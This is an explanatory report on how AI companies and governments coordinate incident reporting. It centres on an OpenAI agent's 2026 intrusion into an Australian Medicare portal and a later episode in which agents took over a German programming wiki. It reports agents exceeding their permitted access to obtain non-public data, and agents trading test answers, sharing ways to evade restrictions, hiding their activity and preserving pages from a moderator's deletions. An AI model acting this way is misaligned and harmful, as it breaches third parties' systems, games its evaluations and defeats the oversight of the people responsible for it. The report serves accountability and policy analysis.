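# How AI companies and governments coordinate external communication and incident reporting

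## Who speaks for an AI company or a government, and to whom?

Many people speak for an AI company. A security engineer writes to another firm about a flaw in its software, a lawyer files a report with a regulator, a policy director answers a minister and a press officer answers a journalist, sometimes in the same week and about the same event. Within a government, a regulator, a cyber agency, a police force and a minister's office may likewise each learn a different part of what happened. Coordinating external communication means keeping these people aware of what the others have said, so that the company can keep its promises and news of an incident reaches whoever has to act on it.

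The subject became political in 2026, when AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) got into the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In one case, the company emailed an Australian agency and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

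An *external channel* is any means by which someone in an organisation communicates with an outside body, such as a mailbox, a portal, a named official or an executive's phone call. A *misalignment incident* is an event in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions, whether or not it breaches anyone's security. An *affected party* is an outside organisation or person whose systems, data or safety an incident affects.

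### The company's side

Incident response was once a job for one technical team. Participants now include leadership, lawyers, public affairs staff, human resources and the owners of the affected systems, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Even more people take part at an AI company, because some incidents concern how a model behaves and have little to do with computer security.

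**Security engineers** mostly address other technical people: software vendors, open-source maintainers, security teams at other firms and government cyber agencies. They give evidence, such as which versions of a program have a flaw and how to reproduce it, and their peers judge them on whether the evidence is right and whether the flaw is fixed in time. They usually follow *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, which means telling a software owner privately about a flaw and agreeing when to publish it. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each report, a programme manager keeps the records and deals with the vendor, and the report normally goes to the vendor's security mailbox or a private reporting page. In some circumstances OpenAI may, without the vendor's consent, tell the public, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security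 Agency (CISA) or a CERT, a team that collects and passes on computer security warnings.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), outside security firms help notify maintainers and *triage* reports, which means first sorting them by type, severity and responsible team. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) generally does not cover reports that outside researchers send to the company, which come under a separate policy.

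**Safety researchers** study what models can do and how they misbehave. They share test results, and sometimes the model itself, with outside evaluators, academics and AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models). In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing models before release. ExecutiveGov reports that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure capabilities that bear on national security. Other researchers judge a safety team by whether its findings hold up.

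Safety and security incidents can overlap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan, and an agent that breaks into a third party's server seems to fall under both.

**Lawyers and compliance staff** address regulators, courts and other parties' lawyers. They submit formal filings and edit what everyone else sends out. Security Magazine observes that when a firm shares information about an intrusion, the legal team often decides which details stay in. These staff succeed when the company meets its duties and admits no more than it must. The two aims can conflict, since an early and candid report may satisfy a regulator but also help a plaintiff.

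**Local offices** deal with national officials and customers in their own country or region, and their success depends on those relationships. Some also have their own legal responsibilities. OpenAI assigns compliance with California's frontier AI law to OpenAI OpCo LLC, and compliance with the European Union's code of practice to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the relevant risks for EU purposes. An official with a question for OpenAI may therefore need to know which of its companies is responsible.

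**Government affairs staff** talk to legislators, ministers and their advisers. Much of what they say is opinion about law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, for instance, urges Congress to build on the frontier AI frameworks of California, New York and Illinois. They also make promises on the company's behalf. After the shootings at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, copying three other ministers, and promised that OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police and get better at detecting banned users who return (O'Leary, 2026). Presumably investigators and engineers do that work, not the policy department, whose managers judge it on access, goodwill and the content of the eventual law.

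**Press officers** speak to journalists and, through them, to everyone else. They give short statements, often before the facts are complete, and they succeed when the coverage is fair to the company and needs no correction. Nelson and colleagues advise preparing a media strategy in advance, because journalists sometimes learn of an incident from someone other than the press office.

**Sales staff** speak to customers, including public-sector ones, about price, performance and security. They are judged on revenue. An assurance they give in a bid or a security questionnaire can end up in a contract, where it binds the company as firmly as a filing does.

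**Executives** may speak to any of these audiences, and they answer to the board, investors and the public for the result. They are also best placed to promise money, staff or a shutdown immediately. A chief executive can settle in a ten-minute call to a minister what would take other staff a month, but the call can leave no written record for the staff who have to carry out what was agreed.

### The government's side

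The public bodies differ as much as the company teams do. The table shows the usual pattern, but any given country will differ from it in some way.

| Public body | Usual counterpart in the company | What it wants to hear | Its own measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Legal and compliance | Complete filings, on time | Companies obey the law, and its decisions survive in court |
| Cyber agency | Security | Technical detail that helps defend other systems | Attacks prevented or contained |
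| AI safety institute | Safety research | Test results, access to models | Sound evaluations that other agencies use |
| Police | Legal, or the team that reviews user accounts | Evidence of crime, warnings of violence | Harm averted, cases that hold up |
| Purchasing department | Sales | Price, terms, assurances | Value for money, no failures after purchase |
| Minister's office | Government affairs, executives | Early warning, and facts fit for parliament | The minister is never the last to know |

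A company that sends the right facts to the wrong recipient gets little help. A cyber agency can use a list of internet addresses within the hour, for example, but a minister's adviser can't do much with it. Before a company contacts the police, somebody there also has to decide whether a user's conversation is serious enough to pass on. Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI employees had considered alerting the authorities months before the killings. O'Leary wrote that the company had closed the account in June 2025 but had seen no credible and imminent planning that met its threshold for a referral at the time.

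Governments have tried to simplify matters for companies by naming a *single point of contact*, which is one person, office or portal that an organisation designates to send or receive its communications on a particular subject. In the US, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and collaborative research. The center's listed tasks include voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations, standards and coordination with the defence, energy and homeland security departments. They don't include taking in incident reports, so a company with a breach to report can't assume that its usual contact for testing is the right one.

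Points of contact also change. CAISSI began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, before taking its present name. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. An unnamed White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent, as a reason. The account rests on anonymous officials, but if it is right, the government's own point of contact had trouble coordinating with the rest of the government.

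Some governments could adopt a *no-wrong-door rule*, which would require any office that receives a report to pass it to the right one. The sender would then not need to know which one that is.

### Four acts that people confuse

When someone says that a company "came clean" about an incident, they could mean any of four things.

- **Making a commitment.** A *commitment* is a statement about future conduct that outsiders can hold an organisation to, whether in law, contract, policy, testimony or conversation. Companies vary in how far they invite this. O'Leary's letter contains the words "we commit", whereas OpenAI ends its disclosure policy by stating that it creates no contract and that nobody should rely on it.
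- **Notifying an authority.** A *notification* is a direct message telling an authority or an affected party that an incident has happened. Some notifications to authorities are compulsory. The European Union requires them for a *serious incident*, its legal category of AI-related harm that companies must report, and California for a *critical safety incident*, its own category of reportable event involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Such laws set a *reporting clock*: the time allowed for a report, counted from the moment at which the organisation legally counts as knowing of the incident.
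- **Notifying an affected party.** The message goes to the organisation or person whose systems, data or safety the incident touched, who may need to close a hole that same day.
- **Disclosing publicly.** *Public disclosure* is publication of an incident to everyone. It may come before, after or without notification.

Nelson and colleagues instead distinguish coordinating a response, notifying, communicating with the public and sharing threat information. They group regulators and affected customers under notification, but their detailed advice describes a separate procedure for each, which different teams may well carry out. They recommend notifying affected third parties in line with law and contracts. For police and regulators, they recommend that designated individuals make the notification, following criteria in the incident plan and with management's approval.

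Different people at an AI company may handle different communications about the same incident. Suppose a fictional company, Larch, asks an agent in an internal test to estimate a region's water use. The agent guesses a password at the regional water company and copies a list of pumping stations. On Monday, a safety researcher finds the episode in the logs. On Tuesday, a security engineer notifies the affected party by emailing the water company's security mailbox. On Wednesday, a compliance lawyer notifies an authority by filing a form with the national AI regulator. On Thursday, the head of government affairs tells a worried minister by phone that Larch will tell the government within 48 hours if it finds another such case, which is a commitment even though nobody has written it down. On Friday, the press team publishes a short account on the company's blog.

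Each of them acted reasonably. But the security engineer, who would have to meet the 48-hour promise, may first read about it in a newspaper. The cyber agency, which could have warned other water companies, has heard nothing from Larch. The lawyer's form describes "unauthorised access" while the blog post describes "unexpected model behaviour", and a journalist who obtains both will want to know which description is correct.

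### Counting the links

A single point of contact is appealing largely because it reduces the number of communication links. If any of five company teams (security, safety research, legal, government affairs and press) may contact any of the six public bodies in the table, there are 5 × 6 = 30 possible links. If the company and the government each have one hub, there are five links from the teams to the company's hub, six from the public bodies to the government's hub, and one between the hubs, for a total of 12.

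The gap widens as the numbers grow. A sixth company team adds six pairs without hubs, but only one link with them. Ten companies with five teams each would make 300 pairs with the same six public bodies, compared with 66 links if every company and the government had a hub (50 inside the companies, 6 inside the government, and 10 between the company hubs and the government hub). With only two teams and two public bodies, there are four pairs without hubs and five links with them.

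Thirty is the maximum number of links. Press officers seldom call the cyber agency, and most pairs have no contact in most weeks. A bigger problem is that counting links doesn't measure how fast communication is or whether it breaks down.

Sending messages through hubs delays them. A direct message takes one step, while one sent through two hubs takes three, from the team to the company's hub, then to the government's hub, then to the body that needs it. If each step takes half a working day, a warning sent first thing in the morning arrives by lunchtime if sent directly, but by lunchtime the next day through the hubs. Queues add to the delay because the hub receives everybody's messages, and an urgent one waits behind routine ones unless someone at the hub can tell them apart.

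If one of the thirty direct links breaks, the other twenty-nine still work, and the public body affected may hear the news from another of the company's teams. If a hub breaks, because nobody reads the mailbox over a weekend or the one official who knew the file has left, all thirty pairs lose contact at once. The person who runs a hub can also deliberately withhold bad news. The usual remedy is a *protected side channel*, which lets staff reach the board or an authority without going through the official spokesperson. This adds at least one link to the twelve and creates a chance that an authority will hear two accounts of the same event.

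## What happened when OpenAI reported its agent's intrusion to Australia?

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a government website that holds statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister's office heard about it 92 days later. The public record is unusually detailed because Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age used them to compile a timeline that shows how slowly the news spread.

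| Who learned of the intrusion | When (2026, Australian time) | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team | By 12 August | At most 54 |
| Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 11 September | 84 |
| Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the signals intelligence and cyber agency | 15 September | 88 |
| Gallagher's office | 17 September | 90 |
| Prime minister's office, AI Safety Institute, National Office of Cyber Security | 19 September | 92 |
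| The public | 24 September | 97 |

### Before the email

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures. Many reports date the intrusion to 18 June because it was still that day in the United States. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* gives the date as 18 July, apparently by mistake.

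Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the intrusion when it happened. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, the company began searching its records for similar behaviour. Information Age reports that the search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and that by October OpenAI was devoting around 7,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI models) and more than US$500,000 a day to it. The search turned up the Medicare episode, which the security team had documented by 12 August.

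The team took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. At 2.42am on Thursday 10 September (9.42am on Wednesday in San Francisco), it emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The team said an OpenAI model had found the flaw, read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The team had no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and it offered to brief the agency's security staff.

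The email disclosed an intrusion, but OpenAI sent it to the mailbox that outsiders use for ordinary bug reports and gave it a bug report's heading. The staff who opened it began checking whether the bug was real.

### Nine days inside the government

Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email at 2.12pm on Friday, during a "daily sweep" of the inbox, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. A sweep at any point in Thursday's working day should have found it, so either nobody did one or somebody missed the message. The agency also has a Cyber Security Operation Centre that works around the clock, but its analysts do not appear in the timeline until Monday night.

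Validation began on Monday 14 September. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a possible vulnerability. On Tuesday his team confirmed the flaw with the help of penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. The agency then informed ASD at 5.26pm and took the portal offline at 6pm.

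Ministers learned of the incident later. On Wednesday the agency decided that McDonald would tell Gallagher's office the next day, at a "regular catchup". After Thursday's briefing, Gallagher asked for an "urgent formal meeting", which she held on Friday. At 5.03pm that day an official in her office circulated a written submission that described the incident as "low impact" and without regulatory implications, but warned of media interest. On Saturday 19 September her team told the offices of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and four other members of the government.

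The words "low impact" probably explain much of this pace. Services Australia had rated the incident "low" on Tuesday, which was reasonable on a security team's scale, where impact means what an intruder took or damaged. Marles later called the impact "relatively minor". But a minister's office had other reasons to worry. Marles described the incident as the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government system, and it involved a company whose agents were already in the news. A rating based only on technical damage gives staff no reason to interrupt a minister, and Gallagher, rather than the agency, was the first to treat the matter as urgent.

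At 4.24pm on Saturday, someone from Gallagher's office texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, which Australia had launched earlier in the year. McDonald replied that it had not, because the first effort had gone into "verification, mitigation and hunt", and that he was happy to speak to the institute the following week. The representative suggested getting some advice to the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Soon afterwards the institute's general manager, Kate Conroy, and an official from the Department of Home Affairs contacted McDonald themselves, so someone else had evidently told them. The institute might have helped to interpret the behaviour of an AI agent, but on this evidence notifying it was not a routine step.

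Services Australia also had a record of handling breaches slowly. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports the national auditor's finding that the agency processed only 27 per cent of confirmed personal data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. Privacy incidents at the agency had more than tripled in four years, to 11,413 in 2024–25. The comparison is loose because the Medicare case went through a different process and involved no known personal data. Still, taking four days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw after opening a stranger's email does not look like an unusual failure for this agency.

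### Parallel conversations

From Wednesday 16 September, several parts of the Australian government were talking to several parts of OpenAI. ASD contacted the company's Australian team "to gain more context" on what the model had done. On Thursday ASD helped schedule a call for the following Tuesday with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, presumably because the local team could not answer everything. Services Australia spoke to OpenAI separately and held "multiple discussions" with it on Saturday.

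Gallagher said that OpenAI had shared details of the flaw, but that officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until Tuesday's technical briefing, National Herald reports. That briefing, the San Francisco call, came 12 days after the email and three days after the prime minister's office heard. The submission of 18 September therefore relied heavily on OpenAI's own account of the damage. The agency's cybersecurity team was still going through its logs that day to check that the model had done no more than OpenAI had reported.

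Nobody had settled who would announce the breach, or when. OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing such incidents on 16 September. At 9.31 on Friday morning, one of Gallagher's staff emailed McDonald about news coverage of six other incidents, all overseas, that the company had disclosed. According to the coverage, OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The staffer asked whether the Medicare breach belonged to either group. The minister's office was using press reports to judge whether OpenAI might soon announce a breach of the minister's own portal, while two agencies were in direct contact with the company.

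McDonald had just spoken to his agency's chief legal counsel about how to approach OpenAI. He later texted the minister's office that he would ask the company to agree to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". This was a reasonable request, since the agency was still checking its logs and repairing the code. But it could have clashed with the schedule OpenAI had just announced to everyone, so whoever took McDonald's call at OpenAI would have needed to know about the schedule before agreeing to anything.

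Marles had also met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This report should be treated with some caution because HeadTopics uses AI to help compile its articles from other outlets' reports. It also leaves open whether Altman knew of the breach when they met. If the date is right, OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion about three weeks before the meeting. Altman then either knew and kept quiet, or met the deputy prime minister without knowing that his company's agent had broken into a government portal. The second possibility would be a failure of communication inside OpenAI, which a briefing before the meeting ought to prevent.

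OpenAI also had the names of Australian officials. In December 2025, on the evening before an announcement event, one of its representatives emailed a press release and a draft blog post to a group that included Treasury staff. The federal industry department later released the email under freedom of information law (DISR, 2026). People working on OpenAI's public launch in Australia could therefore write to officials by name, but nine months later its security team wrote to a public mailbox. The team either did not know of its colleagues' contacts or did not think them relevant.

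Albanese made the breach public on Thursday 24 September, at a press conference in New York. He had already told Altman of his "disappointment" at the delay, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also called the way OpenAI had notified the government "unacceptable". Altman conceded in their conversation that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, according to a Romanian broadcaster's summary of BBC reporting, Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

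The known scope of the intrusion grew after the first public account. Albanese named three other bodies whose websites the agent might have visited: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Marles said that those visits appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. That is hard to reconcile with the later timeline, in which the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute. Information Age reports that by 6 October the confirmed count was at least five federal and state websites, and that some of the data was non-public.

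### Where the 92 days went

OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days. About 54 days passed before it documented the intrusion, and another 29 before it wrote to Services Australia. The remaining nine days passed within the government.

OpenAI reported the intrusion 83 days after it began, but how much of that time passed before the company discovered it is uncertain, because 12 August is only the latest possible date of discovery. OpenAI learnt of the breach in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If it did so on 1 August, the intrusion went unnoticed for 43 days and the company then took 40 to report it. Until OpenAI knew of the breach, only closer monitoring of its agents could have shortened the delay, and a mailbox, hotline or designated official would not have helped. After that, the delay came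 from deciding what to say and when. Where to send the report mattered only from 10 September, when OpenAI was ready to send it.

A perfect system for receiving reports in Canberra could therefore have saved at most nine days. The email sat unread for a day and a half. Services Australia then took about four days to confirm the flaw and tell ASD, and the news took another four to get from ASD to the prime minister's office. Those last four days look the easiest to save, since the government had by then confirmed the facts it needed for a warning. Some of the earlier checking was unavoidable, because a public mailbox attracts mistaken reports and an agency can't shut down a service each time one arrives.

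The portal went offline at 6pm on 15 September, 88 days after the intrusion but only five after the email. For anyone worried that another intruder might use the same flaw, that time matters more than when the prime minister's office learned of the intrusion. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that the time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, HeadTopics reports. If he is even roughly right, the worst part of the delay was the 34 days or more in which OpenAI knew of an open flaw in a government server. The four days in which ASD knew and the prime minister's office did not were embarrassing, but the portal was already offline.

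On this view, using a vulnerability mailbox was more sensible than it later appeared, because it gave the technical details to the people who could fix the vulnerability. But Services Australia could protect only its own systems, and the agent had also visited other public bodies' websites. A central agency such as ASD was better placed to tell all of them to check their logs. OpenAI's single email to one affected party did not ensure that the others would be warned.

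### What OpenAI told parliament

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to appear before parliament's joint select committee on AI on 6 October. Altman had declined to come, according to The Straits Times. Kwon opened with an apology and gave two explanations, each for a different part of the delay.

Kwon said OpenAI had wanted "to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to the affected parties, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Asked why the company had not gone directly to ministers, he said his colleagues had been thinking of the matter "as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact "the technical counterparties", according to KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster. He accepted that this was not good enough.

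Kwon had an obvious interest in making the delay sound like caution, and his first explanation is difficult to test without OpenAI's internal messages. His second fits the tabled emails well, since coordinated vulnerability disclosure normally begins with a message to the owner's security mailbox. But that practice is meant for people who have only found a flaw, and OpenAI's own agent had exploited one in another country's government systems. Lawyers, government affairs staff and probably the chief executive should therefore have been involved. It seems that nobody at OpenAI was responsible for distinguishing between the two situations.

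He described several changes:

- OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, even when it did not fully understand what had happened, and would then give them regular updates.
- It would make sure that it was "going through all the right channels", so that several parts of a government heard the news.
- It was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025.
- It now monitored models in real time during tests, and an alarm went off if one interacted with the internet in a way that it was not supposed to.

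Kwon said that the monitoring had already helped, and that in the week before the hearing OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, which suggests that detection had been the bigger obstacle. But this is one case, described by the company itself, and KBC's report of Kwon's account doesn't make clear whether the 48 hours ran from the intrusion or from the alarm. It also doesn't identify the office that received the notice, so the case is weak evidence that OpenAI had worked out whom to tell.

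The promise to use all the right channels also makes consistency harder, because it means more recipients and more conversations. The Medicare case had already caused confusion with only a handful. Kwon seemed to recognise that the company had been improvising. He said OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its voluntary actions and should probably have consulted more people about how to do it well.

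At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He added that Anthropic would report any such case "within a matter of days, or sooner", which The Straits Times took as a dig at OpenAI. The promise was more precise than anything OpenAI had offered before September, but Anthropic had not yet had to keep it in Australia.

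OpenAI was criticized for reporting late, but Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email, according to Information Age. If a government punishes late reports harshly but can't easily detect unreported incidents, it gives companies a reason not to report at all.

### The reviews and the planned law

The breach led to a confusing number of inquiries. On 24 September Albanese announced a government taskforce to carry out an "urgent and immediate review" and consider a police referral, alongside a forensic investigation with ASD's help. On 29 September OpenAI apologised and said it would set up its own Australian taskforce, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Kwon's committee hearing was part of a wider parliamentary inquiry into AI.

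The most important product was the government's rapid review, which made 18 recommendations. Albanese published them on 10 November and accepted them all. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, ASD, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Some of these bodies were therefore reviewing their own part in the nine days. The government did not release the findings with the recommendations, so outsiders could not see how the review had judged those bodies. The emails tabled two weeks later are much better evidence of what they did.

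Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But the third recommendation only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, among other things. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The government plans to include mandatory protections in AI legislation that it will introduce in 2027. Until such a law passes, companies can largely choose whether to tell the government about incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

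The outline of the law is already visible. The government is considering six obligations for AI companies, UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports from the Guardian's coverage:

- keep safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government promptly of incidents
- allow independent assessments of models
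- publish safety frameworks
- respond when standards and rules change

A new AI safety regulator would oversee companies' controls, evaluate models independently and impose what Albanese called "significant penalties". Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics, which would reduce the incentive to stay silent. Albanese also said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out a proper way to notify the government. The length of the reporting period was still unclear in November.

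Such a deadline would mainly affect the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email. It would have done little to shorten the 54 days before that, unless the duty to maintain safety controls forced companies to watch their agents more closely. Under the less prominent recommendation that applies to the nine days in Canberra, the government would clarify when its own agencies must report and escalate vulnerabilities and cyber incidents. Under other recommendations, agencies would disconnect systems that do not need to be on the internet. Gallagher had already asked for the Medicare statistics to move from the old portal to the government's main open-data site.

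OpenAI looks unlikely to face criminal consequences. Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences", but by November the Australian Federal Police had told the parliamentary inquiry that it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The review recommended that officials consider a separate offence of failing to prevent harm, which would apply in future cases where a developer does not take reasonable measures to stop its model from acting harmfully.

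## How does an AI company decide what to report, and through which team?

OpenAI's security team sent its email about the Medicare intrusion to a public mailbox because, as Jason Kwon told parliament, his colleagues saw the intrusion as a technical matter. In every incident, someone has to decide what kind of event it is, usually before all the facts are in. That decision largely determines which team takes the case and whom the team writes to. It also affects how soon outsiders hear about the incident, though less reliably.

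### From detection to a report

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines how the company should handle an incident. OpenAI may learn of one from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's support ticket, a regulator, a journalist or a review of activity on or off its platform. Staff then decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. A response team contains the problem and works out its cause, scope and impact. OpenAI also checks whether any law requires a report and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", for instance because the company has promised it. If a law requires a report, staff write it from the investigators' findings and send it to the authorities before the deadline.

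External reporting comes last in this description. A lawyer could start on it on the first day, but a team that follows the steps in order will learn a great deal about an incident before it considers who else to tell. Kwon's first explanation for the Medicare delay, that OpenAI had wanted more of the facts, is what one would expect from such a team.

The framework doesn't name the person who decides that an incident is reportable, or the one who signs the report. It does list the officers who may propose changes to the framework itself, including the general counsel, the chief compliance officer and the chief information security officer. Which OpenAI company sends the report depends on the law. The American company is responsible under the Californian rules and the Irish company under the EU rules, so one event could require both to file reports based on the same investigation.

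OpenAI has two response plans, one for safety and one for cybersecurity. The safety plan includes the incidents that California requires the company to report, but some reportable incidents may come under the cybersecurity plan. If the people running the cybersecurity plan check only data breach laws, they could miss a duty to report under a frontier AI law.

### What the label changes

OpenAI staff follow the company's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* for flaws in other organisations' software. They handle correspondence through a dedicated mailing list, which has restricted access to keep it confidential. A member of the disclosure team checks whether OpenAI uses the affected software and, if so, brings in other teams. The policy has no equivalent step for a flaw that an OpenAI agent has already exploited on another organisation's live system, so a security engineer could follow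 the policy correctly and government affairs staff might still not be told.

Flaws in OpenAI's own products follow a different route. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) explains how the company gives such flaws a number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The policy excludes "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and other problems with a model's behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report through "dedicated channels". An outsider therefore has to classify the problem before reporting it, the burden that a no-wrong-door rule would remove.

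The table puts these routes beside the ones for incidents and misalignment.

| Label at OpenAI | Who handles it | Who hears first outside | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in another organisation's software | Security | Vendor or open-source maintainer | No strict timeline for publication |
| Flaw in OpenAI's product that an outsider reports | Security | The person who reported it | Acknowledgement within three business days |
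| Security incident | Security, under the cybersecurity plan | Affected party, and authorities if the law requires it | Legal deadline, if any |
| AI safety incident | Response teams, under the safety plan | Authorities, if the law requires it | Legal deadline, if any |
| Misalignment, before 16 September 2026 | Researchers | Readers of research papers and system cards | None |
| Misalignment, since 16 September 2026 | Safety and alignment teams | The public | Six or 12 business days, or no fixed limit |

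A *system card* is a document about a model's tests and risks that a developer publishes, normally at the model's release.

An agent at Larch, a fictional company, guessed a password at a water company and copied a list of pumping stations. If Larch used OpenAI's old categories, the researcher who found the episode could accurately call it either a security incident or misalignment. If she called it a security incident, Larch's security team would probably tell the water company. If she called it misalignment, the episode might become a paragraph in the next system card, and the water company could learn of it months later, but only if someone there read system cards.

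### The wiki incident

OpenAI faced this problem in the summer of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board. Counts of their activity range from more than 15,000 edits to roughly 18,000 posts.

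The agents traded answers on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They also shared ways to cheat, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing, according to a Reuters story that NDTV ran as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. One agent noticed that the deletions seemed to be in alphabetical order and directed the others to a page whose name began with "ZZZ".

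Outsiders made the episode public. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader who now researches AI, found the messages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent behaviour. With Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published a report on 4 September. They linked the agents to OpenAI because about half had user names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and because server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. These clues were not conclusive, since anyone can pick a user name and Azure has many customers. But the researchers also saw that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site after the episode. The day after the report came out, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

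Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had already known about the incident for weeks, and that officials kept it quiet while executives dealt with the breach of Hugging Face. Four people told Reuters that some investigators had wanted to look more widely at this sort of behaviour but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said the claim about its lawyers was false. It also said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so didn't belong in a report on that breach.

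All these insiders are anonymous, and the dispute about the lawyers cannot be settled from outside. The claim that OpenAI already knew is better supported, because the company's own explanation implies it. In a statement on 5 September, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and published its findings in documents such as system cards. It had already described early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, and it considered the wiki incident similar. Somebody must have looked at the wiki to reach that view. The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately tell Reuters what it had known or why it had waited.

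OpenAI contrasted this with the Hugging Face breach, which it had handled with a traditional security playbook. OpenAI says it began working with Hugging Face immediately and told the public the next day.

The explanation makes sense for research, where a second example of a known behaviour adds little to the first, but much less sense for incidents. A moderator who is deleting thousands of strange pages wants to know where they came from, and OpenAI's description of similar behaviour in a system card doesn't help him. The scale also mattered, because a few early signs of misuse hardly prepare a reader for thousands of messages over several weeks.

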